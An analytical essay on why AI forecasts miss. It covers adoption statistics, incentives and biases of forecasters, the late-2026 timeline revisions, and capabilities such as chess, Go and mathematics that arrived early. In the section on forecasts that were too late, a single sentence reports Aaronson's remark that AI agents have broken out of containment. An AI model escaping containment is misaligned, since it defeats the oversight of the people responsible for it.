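A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. This includes use in any business function, so a shop whose owner drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In another McKinsey figure, from its August 2026 survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Since this is higher than the Census figure for any use of AI, the two surveys must cover very different kinds of company, and one figure can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other.

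Company reports show a similar gap between interest and results. Fortune (2026) reported in March that 70% of management teams at S&P 500 companies had discussed AI on their quarterly calls, but only 10% had quantified its effect in specific uses and 1% its effect on earnings. In November, a long-running Stanford study concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*.

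The public moved much faster. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. This counts against the view that people are simply slow to take up new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue, however, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to a tool differs from using it seriously. They also noted that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply after its first two months, when it had 100 million users, and that it had about 200 million a year later. The slowdown was a poor guide to growth over the next few years.

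Their point about how much people use AI has held up better. Their original essay cited an estimate that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, a figure that the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* also quotes. Use has grown since then, but Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that only 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, while 53% used it at least a few times a year.

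The threshold formula explains the contrast between firms and the public fairly well. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe needs no new equipment or permission, can judge most of the answer at a glance, and loses little if it is wrong. L is small, so the threshold was low enough for early chatbots to cross. A company that lets AI, possibly the same model, approve insurance claims has to reorganise the work and pay for the mistakes.

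The differences between firms are weaker evidence. Lichtenberg reports that most workplaces with more than 250 employees expect to be using AI in six months, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The view predicts such a difference, because large firms can spread the fixed costs over more jobs. But large firms would report more use even without that advantage, because they have more people who might introduce AI. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of introducing it, 92% of firms with 250 employees would use it, compared with 10% of firms with ten.

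In the Census figures, actual use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, which goes against the usual story of slipping dates. Firms were forecasting their own behaviour over a short period, which is easier than forecasting a technology, but they underestimated their use.

### Whether thresholds explain the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". The same complaint applies to thresholds. If the only evidence that a system is below its threshold is that nobody uses it, then calling it below the threshold only restates that nobody uses it. To explain the lack of use, researchers have to measure separately how much the system saves, how much checking it needs and how much harm its errors do, and then show that use changes when these change.

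Some evidence of that kind comes from OpenAI, which offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for almost a year. On any given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5 with a switch that selected such a model automatically, and their use rose dramatically. The models already had the ability, but people had probably not used them because choosing one was a bother or because they didn't know the models existed. In mammography, too, the same kind of software saves a reading where two radiologists look at each image, but not where only one does.

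The order in which doctors have adopted AI also fits this view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a majority of US doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI in some form, including to transcribe dictated notes, where mistakes are usually easy to spot. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are old for this field, and current use may be much higher.

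Even a well-measured threshold explains only part of a delay. It gives the number of nines of reliability a use requires, but the delay also depends on how long each nine takes to reach, which in turn depends on rare errors and missing methods. Fully automatic translation of contracts has as high a threshold today as it had in 1970, but the quality of the translation has improved. In radiology, costs and rules probably explain why the profession grew, and the narrow early tests explain much of why its end seemed so close.

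Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim, that use will lag by decades however fast AI improves, is harder to test. They write that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough make anyone more sceptical of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The best test would be a job in which agents are already reliable enough and errors are tolerable. If firms adopted agents there within a year or two, the main barrier would have been a lack of ability, whereas a twenty-year delay would give Narayanan and Kapoor a strong case. In 2025 they announced a plan to track when agents cross such thresholds, which could supply the dates from which to measure the delay.

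A forecaster can at least look up thresholds. The 36% figure for the time radiologists spend reading images was in print three years before Hinton spoke, and anyone could have found out who would sign the reports by asking a radiologist.

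## The view that the forecasts were at fault

If talking to one radiologist would have improved Hinton's forecast, perhaps nothing delayed the automation of radiology and Hinton just gave a bad date. On this view, the forecasts for self-driving cars, translation and speech recognition were also wrong, and each technology took about as long as a hard one usually takes. The puzzle is then why people gave dates that were too early, and why people remember those forecasts.

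### Who gains from an early date

A founder who says a product is two years away can raise money this year, while one who says fifteen years probably can't. Any embarrassment over a missed date comes years later, so a company can profit from a date that its own engineers doubt. Several of the 2016 promises about self-driving cars came from companies in this position.

Researchers who depend on grants face similar pressure, and speech researchers left unusually clear evidence of it. Moore and Marxer recall that the results of the 1997 survey were "surprisingly negative". The researchers considered how funding agencies might react and agreed not to publish them. By 2003 they felt more secure, and the results of the 1997 and 2003 surveys came out in 2005. Even so, only 4% of respondents in 2003 put their names to their answers, compared with 62% in 2021.

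For eight years, then, outsiders heard mainly from people who had chosen to speak in public. But publishing the survey would not have corrected the dates, because the suppressed dates were also too early, and the overall median was ten years later in the next survey. Most of the 1997 respondents were anonymous and had little reason to impress anyone, so incentives don't easily explain their error.

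Forecasters can also have incentives to predict distant dates. In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Lake Como to discuss the dangers of their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that participants were disingenuous when they called it "too early" to speculate about the effects on society, and that threats to their funding were part of the reason.

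### Judging a machine as if it were a person

A person who translates a difficult page flawlessly at a job interview can probably translate the next page too. Human skills tend to occur together, so one good performance is strong evidence of general competence. But a machine may translate the page well only because its makers prepared it for that page.

Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test, 100 of them can really do the job, and 95 of those 100 pass.

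- If the candidates are people, perhaps 1% of the other 900 pass by luck, which is nine. Someone who passes is then competent with probability 95 ÷ 104, or 91%.
- If they are machines whose makers chose the questions, perhaps half of the other 900 pass, which is 450. The probability falls to 95 ÷ 545, or 17%.

The audience sees the same flawless performance either way. Anyone who judges the machine by the standard for people will be far too confident.

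Early AI researchers made this kind of leap. In a 1957 talk quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Herbert Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that they would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. People can make the same mistake about humanoid robots today. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, complains that the "homes" in their demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. Unlike a person, a robot that can cross such a set may not be able to cross a cluttered living room.

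The habit can also make forecasts too late. A person who can't add four-digit numbers won't be doing research mathematics soon. But Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI models couldn't reliably add such numbers in 2023, and three years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

### How the famous cases were chosen

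Forecasts that come true on time get little attention. Machine translation and self-driving cars became the standard examples because their forecasts failed, so they can't show how often forecasts fail.

Slow technologies are also the subject of more forecasts. Suppose one capability arrives five years after the first forecast and another takes fifty, and somebody forecasts every year that each is nearly here until it arrives. There will be five forecasts about the quick one and fifty about the slow one. Only half of the capabilities were slow, but 91% of the forecasts are about the slow one, and nearly all of those are wrong.

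Selective quotation probably also contributes to early AI research's reputation for overoptimism. *Michie Survey*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Roughly a third expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, a third in 50, and a third later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that this was not especially optimistic for a period famous for absurd optimism. The 20-year and 50-year dates have since passed, so the forecasts were still too optimistic overall, though much less so than the remarks people usually quote.

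People who volunteer a forecast seem to be more optimistic than people who answer a poll. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with seven surveys of similar groups. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade. All six of the collection's public predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

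### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of AI forecasts in bulk. It examined 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They found that 34% of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 39% of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

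One popular explanation is that researchers predict AI in about twenty years because that is near enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another theory, that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

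Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. As a result, five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

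Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that general AI researchers' forecasts are about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. The groups are small, but this is the difference one would expect if optimists choose to work on general AI. The paper also acknowledges that the general AI researchers might know more.

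The finding that predictions cluster at about twenty years away holds up better than the comparison of experts, but it isn't secure. After removing duplicates and other doubtful entries, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. The predicted wait hardly depended on when the prediction was made (a correlation of 0.13), which would mean a slip rate of about 1. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to shrink, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that the finding rests on a limited dataset.

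A constant predicted wait doesn't prove bias either. Suppose human-level AI needs one unpredictable idea, and each year there is a 3.4% chance that somebody has it. The median wait is 20 years, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. If the idea hasn't come after a decade, the median wait is still 20 years, so an honest forecaster would give the same answer every year. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", which people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which they can't. To tell honest forecasters from biased ones, we would need to check whether about half of their twenty-year forecasts came true on time.

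### How Brooks's own forecasts did

Brooks makes dated predictions and scores them in public, which few forecasters do. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of them, on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some give a year before which an event won't happen, others give a year by which it will, and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime". In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic.

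In the latest edition, from the summer of 2026, Brooks settles seven more predictions ahead of their dates, which leaves 19 open. He had been too optimistic about one of the seven, that tourists would be making suborbital space flights more than once a week by 2026. The ones he counts as correct include his predictions that driverless taxis won't reach fifty of the largest US cities before 2028 and that electric cars, which made up under 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, won't reach 30% before 2027. Brooks also sees no solid demonstration yet of a robot that can help an old person out of bed, which he had predicted for 2028 at the earliest.

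Brooks's forecasts are good evidence that the promises of 2016 and 2017 were avoidable. He had much the same public information as the executives but gave later dates, which have mostly held up. He arrived at them by considering the time scales of research and deployment separately.

The scoring makes Brooks's record look somewhat better than it is, though. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 stays correct however late the event comes, so someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every entry would have a perfect record today. Brooks also scores his own predictions, and his category "hemming and hawing" leaves him room to be generous to himself. It covers events that look like what he said would take longer but fall short of the original promise. For the fifty cities, however, he relaxed his definition against his own interest.

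He has also been too pessimistic at times. In January he admitted that he hadn't foreseen how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. He correctly predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already in print, but he had no idea it would be language models. His summer argument about taxis assumed that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026, so reaching fifty in 2027 would take a fivefold increase. Waymo was in 15 by the end of October, which cuts the required increase to a little over threefold, though fifty still looks very unlikely.

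### Forecasts that were too late

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the opposite failure. Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic about AI would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson complains that some people respond to each such event by saying nobody ever doubted it, then name something else that would change their minds.

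The opposite happened to the term "self-driving car". Writing down the milestone beforehand protects against enthusiasts loosening it until it counts as met and sceptics tightening it until nothing counts.

In surveys, AI researchers' forecasts for human-level AI have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reviewed earlier polls and found that forecasts had moved later since 2016, with most falling between 2040 and 2070. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median date for machines that can do people's work as well as people can was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before, a slip rate of −13.

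The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. When the survey asked about full automation of labour instead, the median differed by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The two events may not coincide, but researchers who had thought carefully about both would hardly place them so far apart. The 13-year shift is probably a real change of mood, since the question stayed the same, but neither date deserves much confidence.

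### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's dates.

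Three months later they changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and do without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. His date moved about a year earlier in three months, a slip rate of roughly −4. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

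The main cause was a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

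Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Although he also relies on the METR report, his main argument comes from mathematics, where AI solves well-defined problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because a laboratory mainly needs to know whether a new training method works and can do without a theory of why.

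Much of this agreement comes from one report about one company, so several people revising their dates in the same fortnight is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also stood to gain, because it was about to sell shares to the public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's independent access makes simple hype an unlikely explanation, though it can't remove the uncertainty between 1.3 and 3.

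In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new dates move in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He suspects that many people are only now responding to evidence they should have responded to earlier. If so, their old forecasts had been wrong for months, with dates that were too late.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They differ mainly over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when computing power and data stay roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak. Incentives don't explain this disagreement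 well, because Erdil works for a large AI company and gave the later date.

### What bias alone can't explain

If people always promise too much too soon, every milestone should slip. A steady bias even predicts by how much. Suppose researchers always name half of the true remaining wait, and a capability will really arrive in 2040. In 2000 they say 2020, and in 2006 they say 2023. The slip rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, and it would be 0.5 for every other capability as well. In general,

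slip rate = 1 − (the share of the true wait that forecasters name)

Moore's speech surveys provide a rough test, because the same community answered about many milestones at once:

| Statement | Median in 1997 | Median in 2021 | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2020 | 0.83 |
| Most automated telephone services accept speech | 2002 | 2021 | 0.79 |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 2007 | 2030 | 0.96 |
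| Machines transcribe courts and parliaments | 2020 | 2030 | 0.42 |
| A court rejects a recording because the voice might be a computer's | 2020 | 2025 | 0.21 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes and take it for a person | 2050 | 2030 | −0.83 |

If bias alone produced the rate for cars, respondents must have estimated one twenty-fourth of the true wait. They said ten years in 1997, so the true wait would have been 240 years. For the telephone chat, they must have estimated nearly twice the true wait. No single bias can explain both, because it would have to make people underestimate one wait and overestimate the other.

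The near dates slipped most, which suggests that researchers were too hopeful about whatever seemed almost finished. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because by 2021 a forecast date of 2000 was 21 years past and a date of 2020 only one. The forecast date for telephone chat is harder to explain, because it moved twenty years earlier after neural networks had changed what machines could do.

Faulty forecasting probably accounts for most of the error in short-term promises by people with something to sell, but for much less of the longest delays. A defender of this view could argue that bias is worst where investors are keenest or demonstrations most impressive, which may well be true of self-driving cars in 2016. But the companies building language models have at least as much to gain from predicting early dates, and the predicted dates for general AI have recently moved earlier. Bias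 also explains little of the half-century that machine translation took after its funders had lost faith.

### A record that would settle it

Better evidence would start from a long list of milestones, including dull ones, drawn up before anyone knew which would slip. People with and without a financial stake would give probabilities for each. Someone else would judge the outcomes by rules set in advance, and the same questions would be asked again every year or two.

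Such a record would help distinguish the explanations. If incentives matter, founders should give earlier dates than disinterested experts for the same milestone. If people infer too much from demonstrations, forecast dates should move sharply earlier after an impressive one and then drift back. If the famous cases give a misleading picture of forecasts in general, about half of all milestones should arrive by their median dates. Out of 100 independent milestones, that would probably mean between about 40 and 60, so 25 would be clear evidence of optimism. Real milestones aren't independent, because one new method can bring a dozen forward together, so the record would need to cover many fields and several decades.

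*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about many milestones they expected within ten years, partly so that others could later check how reliable individual experts were. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata collected dated forecasts from that year, and a reader's comment there shows why the rules for judging a forecast must be set in advance. One forecast seemed to be about discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, but its wording covered only tasks that a laureate could do in hours or days.

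Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement is also unusually easy to check, because both have made specific predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

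## Capabilities that arrived on time or early

A good explanation of why driving and translation took so long also has to fit the capabilities that didn't. If rare errors delay everything, for example, they should have delayed theorem proving too. Several capabilities have both a dated forecast and a fairly clear arrival:

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast date | Arrival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
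| A computer beats the world chess champion in a match | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years late |
| The same | David Levy's line through past ratings, 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years late |
| The same | Median of 43 experts and players, 1989 | About 2000 | 1997 | 3 years early |
| A program beats a top professional at Go | Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, 2014 | About 2024 | 2016 | 8 years early |
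| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Median of experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years early |
| The same | Median of superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years early |
| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | Median of AI researchers, 2016 | About 2059 | 2026 | 33 years early |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | The same researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | Not yet | At least 4 years late |

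### Chess

Simon and Newell's chess forecast was one of four, which *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces. They also predicted that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. The theorem took at least 39 years, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s that an automatic prover settled in 1996.

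Later chess forecasters could measure programs' progress. In 1986 Levy, an International Master, extended a graph of programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it reached world champion level in 1994. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a newsgroup discussion, also give the results of the 1989 poll, in which Levy answered 2014. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, three years later than the graph projected and 17 years earlier than Levy's answer in the poll.

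A graph could work because chess strength depended fairly regularly on computing speed. One participant in the discussion cited studies in which looking one ply (a single move by one side) further ahead added about 200 rating points. In 1993 a good program on a home computer was rated about 2,400 and the champion, Garry Kasparov, about 2,800, so the program needed two more plies. If each ply takes six times the computing, two plies take 36 times as much, or about five doublings. With a doubling every 18 months, a home computer would reach Kasparov's level in about eight years, and a machine with special chips, such as IBM's Deep Blue, would reach it sooner. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) credits computer chess with a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences examined.

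Forecasts by people who knew the programs' weaknesses were often less accurate than the graph. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the poll. By March 1993 he expected 2010 to 2020, a slip rate of nearly 4, because programs couldn't judge whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a liability. Deep Blue won four years later. Jonathan Schaeffer likewise thought conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion "for a long time to come" (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*). Both had found real gaps in the programs' knowledge, but deeper search made up for them. Kasparov also underestimated the programs. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall that in January 1988 a journalist asked him if a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000 and he answered "No way", but one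 did so ten months later.

The arrival date is a little arguable here too. Levy (1997) judged Deep Blue to be only among the world's top four players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating didn't pass the best human rating until 2006. By that standard, Levy's graph was off by 12 years and the poll's median was six years too early.

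### Go and protein structure

Go offers about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so faster hardware alone adds much less search depth. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave *Wired* a much better informed guess of ten years, which was still too long. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to judge positions, so its search could ignore nearly all other moves.

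Protein structure prediction has no forecast as clear as these. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, teams have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest targets, the best team scored around 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took part. The structural biologist Janet Thornton told *Nature* afterwards that she had begun to think the problem would not get solved in her lifetime, though her recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand.

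Extrapolation would have given very different answers depending on the years used. A line through the scores of 2016 and 2018 reaches 90 in about 2021, but a line through the decade before 2016 is nearly flat. Extrapolation worked for Levy in chess because the trend there had held for almost twenty years and then continued.

### What forecasters expected of mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in particular fields and some superforecasters, who have outstanding records at forecasting in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI performance, and both groups had thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

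| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

It is fairer to treat the four outcomes as one large surprise, because the same language models improved on all four tests. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'.

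The tournament's participants expected too little progress on AI tests but too much on industrial plant, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Participants also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

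A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, shows an even sharper reversal. The researchers expected AI to be able to do 20 of 32 listed things within ten years. They expected robots to take between five and six years to fold laundry like a shop assistant, and AI to take about 43 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but the mathematics came first. The milestone also requires AI to think up the theorems itself and to do all this routinely, so a strict judge could call it only half met, but even that half came more than thirty years early. A 2019 survey by other researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, but this correction was small compared with what followed.

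AI improved quickly on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. For Tier 4, the hardest part, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically condensed weeks of research into one problem with an answer that a computer can check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, and that Epoch warned AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

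Faulty problems and OpenAI's involvement make the rise slightly less clear-cut than it looks. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. A perfect mathematician might therefore have scored as little as 62% on the old version, though faulty problems can't account for a rise of more than 90 points. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the company had access to 28 of the then 48 problems and their solutions. But when GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems, five of them were among the 20 that Epoch had held back. OpenAI's access also doesn't explain the results of Claude, which comes from a different company.

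Later in 2026, AI moved from test problems to open ones. The Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours was Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Live Science* reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had worked on it, and their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Most open problems remain unsolved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 questions that nobody had answered by August 2026, and henry reports that Astra solved two of them.

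The 10,000 agents help explain how mathematics could move so fast. If each agent, working independently, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A car that completed only one trip in 2,000 would be useless, but the agents' failed attempts do no harm because a proof-checking program can pick out a proof that works.

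### Two jobs in code

Rebuilding the source code of old video games became quick in 2026 for much the same reason. Games are sold as machine code, which a compiler produces from human-readable source code. Hobbyists try to write new source code that compiles into the same program. They check each attempt by comparing the compiled result with the original byte by byte, and any difference means the code is still wrong. Volunteer teams used to spend years on one game. By October 2026, AI was doing so much of this work that the hobbyists' site decomp.dev announced it would close because the work no longer needed a community, *404 Media* reported.

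Formal verification means proving that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a memory error. People write the proof in a language like Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. These properties are narrower than what the seL4 team proved, so the efforts aren't directly comparable. There was no well-known forecast for either one, which is probably common for capabilities that arrive without a long wait.

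### Five features that separate fast from slow

The fast cases have several things in common that the slow ones lack. In this table "yes" counts 1 and "partly" counts ½:

| Capability | Success is cheap to check | Failed attempts cost little | Inputs are bounded | The best result counts, not the worst | Nobody else must change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game decompilation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
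| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4½ |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4½ |
| Research mathematics | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4½ |
| Software verification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4½ |
| Olympiad problems | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4 |
| Protein structure | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 3½ |
| Speech recognition | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | 1½ |
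| Translation | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | 1 |
| Radiology | No | No | Partly | No | No | ½ |
| Driving | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Some entries are debatable. Determining one protein's structure can take a laboratory months, but researchers already had well over 100,000 known structures to train and test on. A chess match adds up several games, so a blunder can lose a game without losing the match.

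The division is suspiciously neat and deserves little weight, because the features come from looking at the cases after their outcomes were known. The eleven rows also amount to far fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence, since chess and Go are similar, as are the mathematics and the code, and the two language tasks. That leaves perhaps six groups, three fast and three slow. A meaningless feature present in three of the six would match exactly the three fast ones one time in 20, so anyone who tried twenty such features would expect one to fit by chance.

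One partial answer is that David Wilkins named some of the same features in the 1991 panel on chess, before most of these outcomes. He pointed out that chess has a built-in measure of performance, while in language understanding it can be hard to tell whether a new idea is an improvement. He also said that researchers working in real-world domains must deal with noise, failed actions and novel phenomena, which chess players can ignore. His points cover the first three columns fairly well, but the last two have no similar early source.

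A more serious problem is that chess had all the same features in 1957, so they can't explain why Simon was wrong by thirty years. Go and theorem proving also took programmers decades. The features seem to explain how long a capability stays *almost* here once it looks close. Computers beat the chess champion nine years after they first beat a grandmaster. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after its first win over a professional, and AI reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad a year after a system missed it by one point. But driving took 25 years to get from the 98% trip across America to a driverless service open to the public.

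Even that comparison is a bit unfair, because the fast cases count as arrived when a system wins or solves something, while driving and radiology count only when people use them. By the standard applied to chess, radiology software arrived in 2017, when a network beat four radiologists on one kind of X-ray. The contrast is partly an artefact of these different milestones, but some of it is real. A proof only has to be found once, and in mathematics and decompilation the demonstration produces the result people want, so there is no long delay between demonstration and use.

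### How the five explanations do

The **rare errors** explanation fits driving. It also fits the quick results in mathematics and code, where one success is enough and near-perfect reliability isn't needed. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% success rate would be dreadful for a car. But the explanation explains little about chess before 1988, when programs lost for ordinary reasons. It also doesn't fit hard speech well, since systems still get about one word in ten wrong there.

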